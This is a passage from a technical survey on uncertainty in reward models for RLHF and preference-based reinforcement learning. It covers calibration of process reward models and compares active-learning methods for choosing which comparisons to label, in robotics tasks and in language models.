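Coste and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.5 worked best for best-of-n sampling. At the KL penalty of 0.01 that worked in their reinforcement learning runs, the derived coefficient would be 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the tuned coefficients may be compensating for calibration errors, but they didn't test the formula on a trained reward model.

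Small ensembles estimate the variance only roughly, and their scores may be far from Gaussian. When four of the five members in the table score the list too high, the Gaussian formula with $\beta = 0.1$ gives it −1.6, which is lower than any member's score, while the exact formula gives 0.16.

Banerjee and colleagues use the variance differently, making the KL penalty stronger for uncertain responses. Their best policy is proportional to

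$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta\sigma^2(x,y)}\right).$$

In a simulation with three possible responses, this reduced the chance of doing worse than the original policy from 39% to 0.15%. The simulation assumes that the variances are known and the errors are independent with mean zero, which rules out shared errors.

The rule also depends on where the reward's zero is set, which is arbitrary. With $\beta = 1$, two responses with a reward of −1 and variances of 1 and 4 get exponents of −1 and −0.25, so the rule favours the more uncertain one. Adding 2 to both rewards reverses the preference. In experiments with language models, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with their method and 80 without it, and the average reward varied less among the policies trained with it. That could mean the variances identified unreliable rewards, but a stronger KL penalty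 would also make the policies more alike by keeping them closer to the original.

### Reward models that score reasoning steps

Some of the clearest measurements on unfamiliar text come from process reward models, which predict whether a language model will finish a partial solution correctly. Researchers can check these predictions by having the language model finish the solution repeatedly and seeing how often it succeeds, so they don't need a gold model or human preferences.

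Park and colleagues tested such a model on MATH500, whose problems resemble its training data, and on harder problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They then corrected it using completions of 500 other problems from the MATH training set. The correction replaces the single score with several quantiles, such as a value that the true probability should exceed 90% of the time. The table gives the expected calibration error for four of the six language models, using the median as the corrected prediction.

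| Language model | MATH500, original | AIME, original | MATH500, corrected | AIME, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| R1-Qwen, 7B | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

For the two Qwen models, the original error was more than three times as large on the unfamiliar problems, and nearly all of it was overestimation. For R1-Qwen, overestimates accounted for 97% of the squared error on AIME, compared with 71% on MATH500. Temperature scaling and other corrections that adjust all scores by the same rule typically failed on AIME.

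The corrected figures look better than they should because success on AIME is rare. The smallest Llama model solves only 0.4% of the problems in one attempt, so a prediction close to zero is almost always right. Weighting every bin equally still gives errors of 0.40 for the larger Llama model and 0.28 for Qwen 2.5. The quantiles also aren't a posterior, because the network extrapolates them to new problems just as it extrapolates the score, and nothing makes them spread out where data are missing.

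Park and colleagues used the predicted probability to decide how many responses to generate, up to 64. The original reward model's overconfident predictions led to an average limit of 1.25 responses per AIME problem, although even the strongest language model solved only 14% of the problems in one attempt. Using the corrected model's cautious 10% quantile raised the limit to between 58 and 64.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate two causes of such errors. Let $q_1$ be the true chance of success for the language model that produced the training data, and $q_2$ the chance for the one now in use. The error of a score $r$ is then

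$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2).$$

The first part, the reward model's own error, was centred near zero on familiar problems that combine text and images, but was much larger on a set of geometry problems left out of training. The second part appears when a weaker language model replaces the first one. The same half-finished solution is then less likely to succeed, so the old score is too high. A posterior fitted to the first language model need not widen in response, because the change is in what the score should predict.

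BayesianPRM trains several reward heads on one shared network and gives each a fixed random prior. A second, small network weights the heads by their predicted reliability on the current solution. BayesianPRM then multiplies each weight by $e^{-r_m/\beta}$, where $r_m$ is the head's score, which gives low-scoring heads more influence. The adversary of Hahami and colleagues shifts the posterior in the same way. BayesianPRM uses the average score under the new weights, so for a Gaussian posterior the penalty would be $\sigma^2/\beta$, twice that of Hahami and colleagues.

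Reweighting the heads lowered the expected calibration error from 0.26 to 0.19, averaged over four test sets, and raised the accuracy of best-of-16 sampling from 55.0% to 56.5%. On MathVision, the test set where the ordinary reward model had the largest calibration error, that error fell from 0.32 to 0.21, but overestimates still made up 86% of the squared error. Reweighting can't remove an overestimate that all the heads share. For example, if their scores are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and the true probability is 0.5, every weighted average is at least 0.7.

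## Does asking about uncertain comparisons save labels in games and robotics?

A posterior can also help decide which comparisons to collect. In active learning, a program scores a pool of possible questions using a rule called the acquisition function, then asks the annotator the highest-scoring ones. This saves labels if the reward model needs fewer answers than it would with randomly chosen questions.

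### Scoring a question before asking it

Suppose a program has $M$ reward functions, drawn from a posterior or taken from an ensemble. For each pair of clips in the pool, it computes $p_m$, the probability that A wins under reward function $m$, and the average $\bar p$. The entropy of an answer with probability $p$ is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 1 bit for a coin flip and 0 for a certain answer. Three acquisition functions are common:

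- Predictive entropy is $H(\bar p)$, the uncertainty about the answer from all causes.
- Disagreement is $f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the fraction of reward functions that rank A above B.
- Information gain is $H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$. The second term is the aleatoric part, so subtracting it leaves only the epistemic uncertainty.

| Sampled probabilities that A wins | Predictive entropy | Disagreement | Information gain |
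|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half 0.51, half 0.49 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0003 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Half 0.95, half 0.55 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.17 |

In the first row, every reward function gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, so the answer can't favour one function over another. In the third row, an answer raises the probability of one half of the functions from 0.5 to 0.9. This reduces uncertainty about which half is right from 1 bit to 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bits. Predictive entropy is the same in both rows. Disagreement is misleading in the second and fourth rows because it ignores how strongly each function prefers a clip. It is also coarse in a small ensemble. With three members it can only be 0 or 0.22, so many pairs tie.

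How much this matters depends on the annotator. Many experiments use an oracle, a simulated annotator who always picks the clip with the higher true reward. If the program models the annotator this way, each reward function predicts the answer with certainty, and information gain reduces to $H(f)$, which ranks pairs in the same order as $f(1-f)$. Disagreement is therefore a good score for an oracle. Information gain should do better when answers get noisier as the two rewards get closer, as they do under the Bradley–Terry model.

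None of the three scores measures whether the answer would improve the policy. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) describes the ideal score as the expected improvement in the agent after it retrains on the new reward. Computing this score is intractable because it requires averaging over everything the retrained policy might do.

### Agents that ask while they learn

Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which their ensemble, usually of three reward models, disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation and compared it with choosing pairs at random. The tests used 700 oracle answers and five runs for each simulated robot task, and 5,500 answers and three runs for each Atari game. In some tasks, choosing by disagreement led to worse performance than choosing at random.

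PEBBLE is a training method that learns more from each answer. The agent first explores without preferences, earning a bonus for reaching states far from those it has already visited. It then learns from comparisons, and whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards for all the agent's past experience. Lee and colleagues compared ways of choosing questions over ten runs with an oracle. Disagreement and predictive entropy both beat random choice on Quadruped, in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, but not on the simpler Walker and Cheetah tasks. With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in all three tasks, so there may have been little room for improvement on the simpler ones.

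*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, added two methods that choose varied pairs. Coverage sampling chooses pairs so that every candidate is close to one of them. Hybrid sampling keeps the most uncertain pairs, then chooses a varied set from them. On Quadruped, again over ten runs, disagreement and entropy performed best. Coverage sampling was no better than random choice and made selection slower.

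The benchmark also includes an annotator who can call two clips equal. With 2,000 questions, choosing them by uncertainty produced more ties and still led to higher returns. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that uncertain questions are informative. But a tie is also useful training data, because it indicates that the two clips have similar rewards. An annotator who had to pick a winner would answer such pairs almost at random, so the advantage may not carry over to forced choices.

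### Choosing questions from recorded behaviour

Shin and colleagues took their questions from existing recordings and then trained policies on those recordings alone. They first checked whether the usual benchmarks need a learned reward by replacing every recorded reward with zero, or with the average reward, and retraining the policies. In 12 of 17 tasks, the better of these trivial rewards lowered the score by less than 20% of the range between the worst and best scores. On expert recordings of Hopper, a one-legged robot, a policy trained with a constant reward scored 617, compared with 572 for one trained with the true reward.

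This happens because advantage-weighted regression, the algorithm used here, trains a policy to copy recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to more reward than expected. If every reward is zero, every action gets the same weight and the policy imitates the recordings, which is enough to perform well when they show an expert. A constant reward can even help when episodes vary in length, since it favours the behaviour that lasted longer.

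The other five tasks are a fairer test. The table gives the policies' scores when an oracle answered the questions, on a scale where the true reward gives 100 and a random policy gives 0. The ensembles had seven members, and dropout used 30 masks.

| Task | Random questions | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
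| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

Ensemble disagreement scored highest in three tasks, and dropout did worse than random questions in nine of ten comparisons. Shin and colleagues write that ensemble disagreement beat random questions in all five tasks, but in merging traffic it scored 89.0 and random questions scored 110.1. Each score is an average over only three seeds. The kitchen figures look dramatic partly because training on the true reward gave a raw score of only about 0.3 there.

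The results differ when judged by the accuracy of the reward models. Shin and colleagues measured how often each model ranked unseen pairs correctly in six tasks, the five above and Hopper. After ten rounds of questions, the actively trained models beat the randomly trained ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, and dropout accounted for 11 of those wins. On HalfCheetah, choosing questions by dropout disagreement gave an accuracy of 0.875 after 100 answers, a third fewer than the 150 that random questions took to reach 0.873.

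A more accurate reward model didn't reliably produce a better policy, though. In the medium maze, dropout with information gain had an accuracy of 0.756 and a policy score of 44.4, while random questions had an accuracy of 0.686 and a policy score of 71.6. Average accuracy over random pairs counts all errors equally, but errors about the behaviours a policy is choosing between harm it most.

The ranking of methods also changed with the algorithm that trained the policy. Under conservative Q-learning, which lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the recordings, ensemble disagreement scored lower than random questions in both mazes (54.8 against 87.0, and 33.1 against 41.1). Ensemble information gain scored 100.4 and 115.4. These results don't support a general preference for disagreement over information gain, or for ensembles over dropout.

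### Five posteriors on twelve tasks

Zhou and Biyik ran the broadest of these tests. Their 12 tasks cover simulated walking robots, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. They ran each task with 12 seeds. Each method started with eight answers and then got 60 more, to questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs of clips. The simulated Bradley–Terry annotator chose the clip with the lower return roughly 5–15% of the time.

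The measure was the log-likelihood of held-out answers, averaged over the learning curve so that early progress counts. Questions were chosen by information gain. In the table, the subspace filter with chosen questions has a baseline value of zero, and the other values are calculated from the reported differences.

| Posterior | Random questions | Chosen questions | Gain from choosing | p-value |
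|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace filter | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Sampled last layer | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Ensemble of five | −0.17 | −0.05 | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace, whole network | −0.25 | −0.21 | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Dropout | −0.23 | −0.25 | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing questions helped the ensemble, the sampled last layer and the Laplace approximation, but not dropout. Zhou and Biyik conclude that their filter does no better with chosen questions than with random ones.

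The choice of posterior mattered more than the choice of questions. The filter with random questions did better than the ensemble with chosen ones, and switching from the ensemble to the filter gained more (0.16) than choosing the ensemble's questions (0.12). The ensemble's gain may have been large partly because it started out worse, with more room to improve than the filter and the sampled last layer.

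The acquisition function mattered too. When Zhou and Biyik used disagreement or predictive entropy, neither the filter nor the sampled last layer beat random questions. Information gain worked best overall and entropy worst. This seems to conflict with PEBBLE, where entropy did well, and with Shin and colleagues' preference for disagreement. The annotators may explain some of the difference, because both earlier experiments used an oracle, while Zhou and Biyik used a noisy annotator. With a noisy annotator, pairs with nearly equal rewards can have high entropy and high disagreement but provide almost no information. This explanation is a guess, since no one has compared the three acquisition functions on the same tasks with both kinds of annotator.

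Choosing questions also takes computing time. Over 60 questions, it added about 2 minutes to the filter's 10 and about 209 minutes to the sampled last layer's 572. With the sampled last layer, few annotators would wait an extra three and a half minutes between questions for a gain of 0.03.

The policies trained on these reward models were similar despite large differences in log-likelihood. Many of the recordings come from the same collection that Shin and colleagues examined, and Zhou and Biyik's policies also learned by advantage-weighted copying. The similarity may therefore reflect the recordings more than the rewards.

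The evidence on calibration is narrower. The filter's low expected calibration error, described earlier, comes from one walking task with three seeds. Diagrams that pool predictions from all the tasks also favour the filter, along with the sampled last layer. But pooling can hide errors if a method is overconfident in one task and underconfident in another.

### Questions about behaviour that no longer occurs

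Information gain counts all uncertainty about the reward equally, whether or not removing it would improve the policy. For example, an agent that has learned to walk still has many recordings of its early falls. If a question about two ways of falling would give 0.5 bits and a question about two ways of walking would give 0.3, information gain selects the question about falling, although the answer won't help a policy that no longer falls.

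The opposite mistake is to stop asking too soon. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their answers at the start of training, the policy moved on to behaviour that those answers didn't cover, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

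One remedy is to draw candidate questions only from recent clips while still training on the old answers, so that the reward model keeps penalizing falls. The timing of the questions seems to matter less. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues compared a steady rate of questions with rates that rose or fell during training, and found no large gain from either in most tasks. Using recorded data avoids part of the problem because the pool of clips never changes, but a policy can still combine recorded fragments into behaviour that no clip shows in full.

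Clips from the start of training are hard to compare because an untrained agent moves at random, and a person can't say much about which of two random movements is better. PEBBLE's exploration phase is meant to supply more varied and coherent clips before the first question. On Quadruped, it improved both the speed of learning and the final result.

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea throughout the rest of training. They add the standard deviation across three reward models to the agent's reward, with a weight that shrinks over time. The agent therefore tries behaviour whose reward is uncertain, which then enters the pool. The drone experiment described earlier used a similar bonus.

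They tested the bonus with PEBBLE on simulated robot-arm tasks, with an oracle and five runs per setting. When the arm had to sweep an object into a hole, the success rate was 0.9 with the bonus and 5,000 answers, but 0.8 without it even after 10,000. When it had to unlock a door, 2,500 answers gave a success rate of 0.80 with the bonus and 0.64 without. The saving looks substantial, but results varied widely between runs. Several results were 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give. The bonus also uses the uncertainty of single rewards, so part of the bonus may come from arbitrary offsets between the three models.

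### Weak early estimates and repeated questions

Active learning needs a usable posterior before it has much data. On HalfCheetah, Shin and colleagues varied how many random questions they asked before choosing questions by ensemble disagreement. The advantage of choosing was clearest after 50 random questions, with a score of 41.6 against 34.2. It was smaller after 25, which they attribute to an ensemble too poorly trained to estimate its own disagreement. It was also smaller after 100, when the answers to random questions had already produced a good reward model. The useful range may therefore be narrow, and a researcher who doesn't know the task in advance can't easily find it.

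Asking several questions at once can also waste answers, because the highest-scoring pairs are often nearly identical, like the two questions about short responses in the earlier example.

Coverage and hybrid sampling address this by keeping the chosen pairs far apart, but distance between clips isn't the same as difference in what their answers would reveal. A more direct method scores the whole batch:

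$$H(Y_1,\dots,Y_k) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(Y_i \mid \theta_m),$$

where $Y_i$ is the answer to question $i$. The first term is the entropy of all the answers together, so repeated questions add little to it. It requires the same sampled reward function to score every question in the batch, as an ensemble or an epistemic neural network does. Zhou and Biyik avoid the problem by updating after every answer, which their filter can do quickly.

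### Real annotators

Simulated annotators probably make answers look more valuable than they are. An answer from an oracle, which is always correct, can give a full bit. If an annotator picks the wrong clip 10% of the time, an answer gives at most 0.53 bits, and if the error rate is 25%, it gives at most 0.19. Both learning methods tested in B-Pref chose questions by disagreement, and both often performed poorly when annotators gave wrong answers. Real people may also err most on the pairs an uncertain reward model selects, if those pairs are confusing to watch.

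The two tests with human answers showed no clear saving. Shin and colleagues asked six people 100 random questions each about the medium maze, then trained reward models on 15 of each person's answers. Policies scored 119.8 on average when those 15 were chosen at random, 117.3 when they were chosen by ensemble disagreement, and 105.8 when they were chosen by dropout disagreement. With all 600 answers in one pool, random choice scored 122.5 and ensemble disagreement 122.6. Shin and colleagues suggest that a pool of 100 offers too little to choose from. The task may also have been too easy to show a difference, since even training on the true reward gave a score of only 134.6.

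Zhou and Biyik ran the other test on crowd-sourced answers, across all 12 tasks with five seeds each. None of the five posteriors did better with questions chosen by uncertainty than with random ones. Choosing questions this way can't help much when the uncertainty comes from a model that doesn't fit its annotators, such as one that assumes a single reward function for many people.

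## Does asking about uncertain comparisons save labels for language models?

Reported label savings for language models range from none to a factor of ten. Some programs choose pairs from a fixed pool of prompts and responses, while others have the language model write new responses during learning and choose which two to compare. A fixed pool allows tests with real human answers, because people can label the whole pool in advance and the program sees only the labels it requests. Newly written responses have no labels yet, so experiments that use them rely on another model as the annotator.

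### Choosing pairs from a fixed pool

Gleave and Irving used their pool of 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The program saw 16 random pairs at a time and picked one to label, until it had 4,096 labels. They compared random choice with three other rules:

- Pick the pair whose predicted win probability is closest to one half.
- Pick the pair whose predicted win probability varies most across the ensemble (the variance rule).
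- Draw one ensemble member at random and pick the pair to which it gives the highest reward.

Over five runs, none of these rules was significantly more accurate than random choice, on either Reddit posts or news articles.

The first rule may fail because, like predictive entropy, it also favours pairs with noisy answers. The variance rule should avoid this problem. Gleave and Irving attribute that rule's failure mainly to the weak correlation between variance and error that they found with a gold model. They add that if all the pairs in a pool are about equally informative, no rule can do much better than random, whatever posterior it uses.

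Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, found another cause in the same data, which is that prompts repeat within a batch. They requested labels in batches of 320 because annotators work in parallel and retraining after every answer would be too slow. The pool has about 14,000 distinct prompts, and each appears six or seven times on average, with different summaries. When they ranked pairs by information gain alone, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct, and one prompt appeared more than ten times in the first batch.

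Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term that rewards variety among the prompts. It picks the pair with the highest value of

$$U(x, y_1, y_2) + \beta\, \mathcal{H}(X \cup \{x\}),$$

where $U$ is the information gain from comparing responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to prompt $x$, and $X$ is the set of prompts chosen so far. The information gain comes from an ensemble of small heads on a frozen language model. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how widely the chosen prompts spread out in the language model's embedding space. Apart from constants, the entropy term for a candidate prompt is

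$$\log D(x) - \psi\big(n(x)+1\big).$$

$D(x)$ is twice the distance from the prompt to its 13th nearest neighbour in the whole dataset, so it favours unusual prompts. $n(x)$ counts the chosen prompts closer than that neighbour, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The first chosen neighbour lowers the term by 1, the second by a further 1/2 and the third by 1/3.

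Melo and colleagues set $\beta = 0.01$. Suppose two pairs share a prompt and both have an information gain of 0.050, while a third pair has a gain of 0.045 and an equally unusual prompt with no chosen neighbours. The program picks one of the first two, which lowers the other's score by 0.01, so it picks the third pair next. This adjustment needs no new answers or retraining, so the program can make it after every choice within a batch.

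BAL-PM needed 33% fewer Reddit labels than random choice to predict held-out Reddit comparisons equally well. It needed 68% fewer Reddit labels to do as well as random choice on comparisons between news summaries, which were used only to test it on unfamiliar text. Choosing comparisons by information gain alone did no better than random choice on Reddit, which agrees with Gleave and Irving's result, though it did help on news. With larger base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, BAL-PM still saved 31–33% of the labels on Reddit.

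Removing either information gain or the entropy term, which rewards variety, made BAL-PM worse, so the saving doesn't come from variety alone. Replacing information gain with predictive entropy made it much worse. Annotators agree only about 60–75% of the time in tasks like this, so predictive entropy selects many pairs on which people simply disagree. Uncertainty estimates from dropout worked less well than those from the ensemble, but they too improved when Melo and colleagues added the entropy term.

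BAL-PM's label count leaves out another 33,083 labelled comparisons that Melo and colleagues used to decide when to stop training and to tune settings such as $\beta$. That is more than the 24,000 labels BAL-PM had requested by the end, and a project that pays for its labels would have to count at least some of them. With its 24,000 labels, BAL-PM matched a model trained on the entire pool of 92,858. If the 33% saving held at that level, random choice would need about 36,000 labels, so most of the reduction would come from the pool having more labels than the model could use.

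Active selection can also save labels when the answers contain little noise. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, had a reasoning model mark the steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. Their program requested labels only for solutions where an ensemble of heads disagreed or the average prediction was uncertain. With half the labels, the resulting model matched one trained on all 100,000 solutions at finding the first wrong step. Using both kinds of uncertainty worked better than using either alone. Predictive uncertainty probably helps here, unlike in BAL-PM, because whether a step is correct is less a matter of opinion than which summary is better.

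### A proof about rare prompts

Das and colleagues use a last-layer posterior to choose both the prompt and the two responses, picking the comparison whose reward gap has the largest posterior standard deviation. They prove that choosing prompts at random can leave an error that this rule would remove.

In one example, every prompt has two responses, A and B, and A is always better by the same amount. A's features minus B's are (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where the difference is (−0.5, 0.87). The true weights are proportional to (0.5, 0.87), so the second feature matters, but only a comparison on the exceptional prompt can reveal this.

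With 10,000 prompts and 500 random questions, there is about a 90% chance that the questions miss the exceptional prompt and A wins every comparison. Maximum likelihood then puts all the weight on the first feature and scores B higher on the exceptional prompt. The active rule would select that prompt by its second question, because the second feature would still be untested.

The size of the harm depends on the measure. Das and colleagues use the loss on the worst prompt, which is 9.2 units of reward in this example. The average loss over all prompts is less than 0.001. The proof is therefore a reason to use active learning when rare prompts, such as those about unusual safety problems, matter, but it doesn't predict a large saving on an average test set. For their own rule, Das and colleagues prove that the worst-prompt loss shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ labels, apart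 from logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes about four times as many labels.

In experiments with GPT-2 on film reviews and Gemma-2B on assistant dialogues, choosing uncertain comparisons reportedly gave better results than using random prompts. These experiments use the simplified matrix, which omits the factor $w$ and can misjudge which features are most uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that researchers haven't fully studied how good local approximations based on this kind of matrix are when the reward model is a deep network.

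### Generating responses that might be the best

When the language model writes new responses, the program has far more pairs to choose from. Dwaracherla and colleagues had Gemini Nano write 100 responses to each prompt, which makes 4,950 possible pairs. Their best method, double Thompson sampling, chooses a pair as follows:

1. Draw a reward function from the epistemic neural network, in this case one of ten heads, and take the response it scores highest.
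2. Draw again and take the response that the new function scores highest.
3. If both draws give the same response, repeat step 2. After 30 failed attempts, pick the second response at random.

A response can therefore be included in a comparison because it is the best under some plausible reward function. The variance rule does not require this. Suppose there are four responses and two equally likely reward functions.

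| Response | Reward under function 1 | Reward under function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | −1 | −4 |
| D | −4 | −1 |

Double Thompson sampling compares A with B, because each is the best response under one of the functions. The variance rule compares C with D, because the predicted probability that C wins is 0.95 under one function and 0.05 under the other. That gives a variance of 0.20, compared with 0.05 for A against B. But C and D are both poor responses, so knowing which is worse won't help the program find a good one.

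Dwaracherla and colleagues tested each reward model by using it for best-of-100 sampling and measuring how often the simulated annotator preferred the result to an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Random pairs took 30,000 labels to reach a win rate that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many. The variance rule did very well at first but later fell far behind.

They also tried methods with a single reward function to see what uncertainty contributes. The best of these was Boltzmann exploration, which picks responses at random but favours those with high predicted rewards. It did better than random pairs but much worse than double Thompson sampling. For one prompt, the annotator preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time, but both methods predicted the opposite at some point during training. Double Thompson sampling corrected its prediction because the heads still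 disagreed about this pair, while Boltzmann exploration ended with the wrong preference.

The tenfold figure depends on how the reward models were trained. Each kept only the latest 3,200 answers for further training. A learner that receives 30,000 random comparisons and discards most of them may do worse than one that trains on all 30,000, so the saving might be smaller against a stronger baseline. The language model also stayed fixed. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) uses a similar two-draw rule but also trains the language model, so the candidate responses change as it learns.

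Cercola and colleagues apply a version of this idea to a last-layer Laplace approximation. They pick the first response by posterior sampling, as in step 1. They then choose its rival using a mixture of two scores, one favouring responses likely to win and the other favouring comparisons with high variance. A setting $\alpha$ controls the mixture, from only the variance at $\alpha = 0$ to only the predicted wins at $\alpha = 1$.

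| Labels | Random pairs | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (average of three runs) | 0.561 | 0.596 | 0.597 | 0.593 |
| 3,500 (one run) | 0.549 | 0.587 | 0.616 | 0.635 |

The figures are the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. After 1,400 labels, the choice of rival made little difference. After 3,500, the most accurate version ignored the variance when choosing the rival. The improvement over random pairs may therefore come mainly from comparing strong responses with each other. Every version used posterior sampling to choose the first response, so these results can't show how much the posterior contributed. They also can't show how many labels the active methods save. Random pairs were no more accurate with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, so the extra labels produced no gain that the active methods could match with fewer.

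### What a tenfold saving includes

The largest claimed saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). Their method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary offline training with 200,000. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback answered the comparisons and also judged the final win rates.

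The method differs from the offline baseline in three ways:

- **Online updates.** Offline training collects all its comparisons from the original language model before it trains a new policy. The new method updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 answers, so later comparisons are between better responses.
- **An affirmative nudge.** The policy update for a response is proportional to $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that it beats the other response in its pair. The nudge adds a small positive constant to this signal. Without it, performance in online training eventually collapsed unless they lowered the learning rate, which slowed progress.
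- **Uncertainty.** The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the variance rule picks which of the 120 possible pairs to compare. The variance comes from 100 small heads with random priors.

One comparison by Asghari and colleagues isolates the third change. Their "online RLHF" method also updates after every 64 answers and uses the nudge, but it compares two of the 16 responses at random. It also has a simpler reward head, though they found that the larger head didn't improve the methods without uncertainty. They report that both online methods did much better than offline training, and that the one with uncertainty did best. They plot the two win rates but don't state how many labels the uncertainty saved. The tenfold figure is for all three changes together, so if the other two did no harm, it is an upper limit on what uncertainty contributed.

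Even this comparison doesn't show that a posterior is necessary. When Asghari and colleagues asked for the sentiment of a text, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Choosing pairs at random will sometimes waste a label on two answers that mean the same thing. A simple filter for duplicate answers could avoid that without estimating reward uncertainty, but Asghari and colleagues didn't test one.

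They also predict that the saving will grow to a factor of 1,000 once their method has a million labels. To get this figure, they fit the following curve to the win rate of each method after $n$ labels:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}.$$

The offline curve must then remain accurate up to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as were tested. The prediction is also sensitive to the exponents. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a 1,000-fold saving at a million imply that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.5, the saving at a million labels would be about 70-fold.

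### When random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection. The experiments trained policies with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, using an online version of direct preference optimisation that compares the policy's own latest responses. Several reward models and three versions of GPT-5 provided the labels. The same judge that labelled a run also measured the trained policy's win rate against its starting point.

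The active method first selects the prompts for which the policy's own responses have the highest entropy. Among these, it picks the response pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, which it computes from the policy's log-probabilities. Across 27 combinations of task, judge and model, random pairs gave a higher average win rate in 17 and the active method in 10. Random pairs did better in all six combinations with GPT-5 judges. Each combination had only three runs, and many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

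Win rates aren't always a good measure of quality. One Gemma-2B policy had a win rate above 0.70 even though it gradually stopped answering and produced only empty responses by step 500. Oh and colleagues therefore also tested the policies on seven standard benchmarks. On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 and 12.4 percentage points under two of the judges when it trained on random pairs, but almost nothing with active selection. The standard deviations with random pairs were 15.9 and 14.1 points, which suggests that a few runs collapsed while the others were fine. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may prevent such collapses in fragile models, but it didn't do so reliably. On the instruction-following task, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with active selection under one judge and gained 1.1 with random pairs.

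Active selection also lengthened each round of questions and training from 9 seconds to 181. A posterior over small heads may require much less computation, since the additional heads in Asghari and colleagues' model increased the number of parameters by less than 5%.

These results are evidence against a popular shortcut, but they don't test a posterior over rewards. High policy entropy means the language model could write many different responses, not that their rewards are uncertain. The second step even tends to select comparisons whose answers the model can already predict. If the implicit reward gap is 3, the Bradley–Terry model predicts the winner with probability 0.95, so the answer's entropy, and therefore its maximum information gain, is only 0.28 bits. A rule based on information gain would often choose a pair with a smaller gap. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only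 one active method.

The study shows that random pairs of fresh responses are a strong baseline. This agrees with the results of Asghari and colleagues, whose online method was much better than offline training even with random pairs.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Pairs | Source of uncertainty | Baseline | Labels from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Fixed pool | Fine-tuned ensemble | Random pairs | People | No significant gain |
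| Melo and colleagues | Fixed pool | Ensemble of heads, plus prompt variety | Random pairs | People | 33% fewer labels, or 68% fewer when tested on news |
| Duan and colleagues | Fixed pool of solutions | Ensemble of heads and average prediction | Random solutions | Reasoning model | 50% fewer labels |
| Das and colleagues | Fixed set of prompts | Last layer | Random prompts | Bradley–Terry annotator (in the proof) | Removes a worst-case error; no general saving |
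| Dwaracherla and colleagues | New responses, fixed language model | Ten heads | Random pairs | Simulated annotator | About 90% fewer labels |
| Cercola and colleagues | New responses | Last-layer Laplace | Random pairs | Reward model | Accuracy of 0.597 against 0.561 |
| Asghari and colleagues | New responses, changing policy | 100 heads | Offline training | Simulated annotator | Over 90% fewer labels, from three changes |
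| Oh and colleagues | New responses, changing policy | Policy entropy and reward gap | Random pairs | Reward models and GPT-5 | Lower win rate in 17 of 27 cases |

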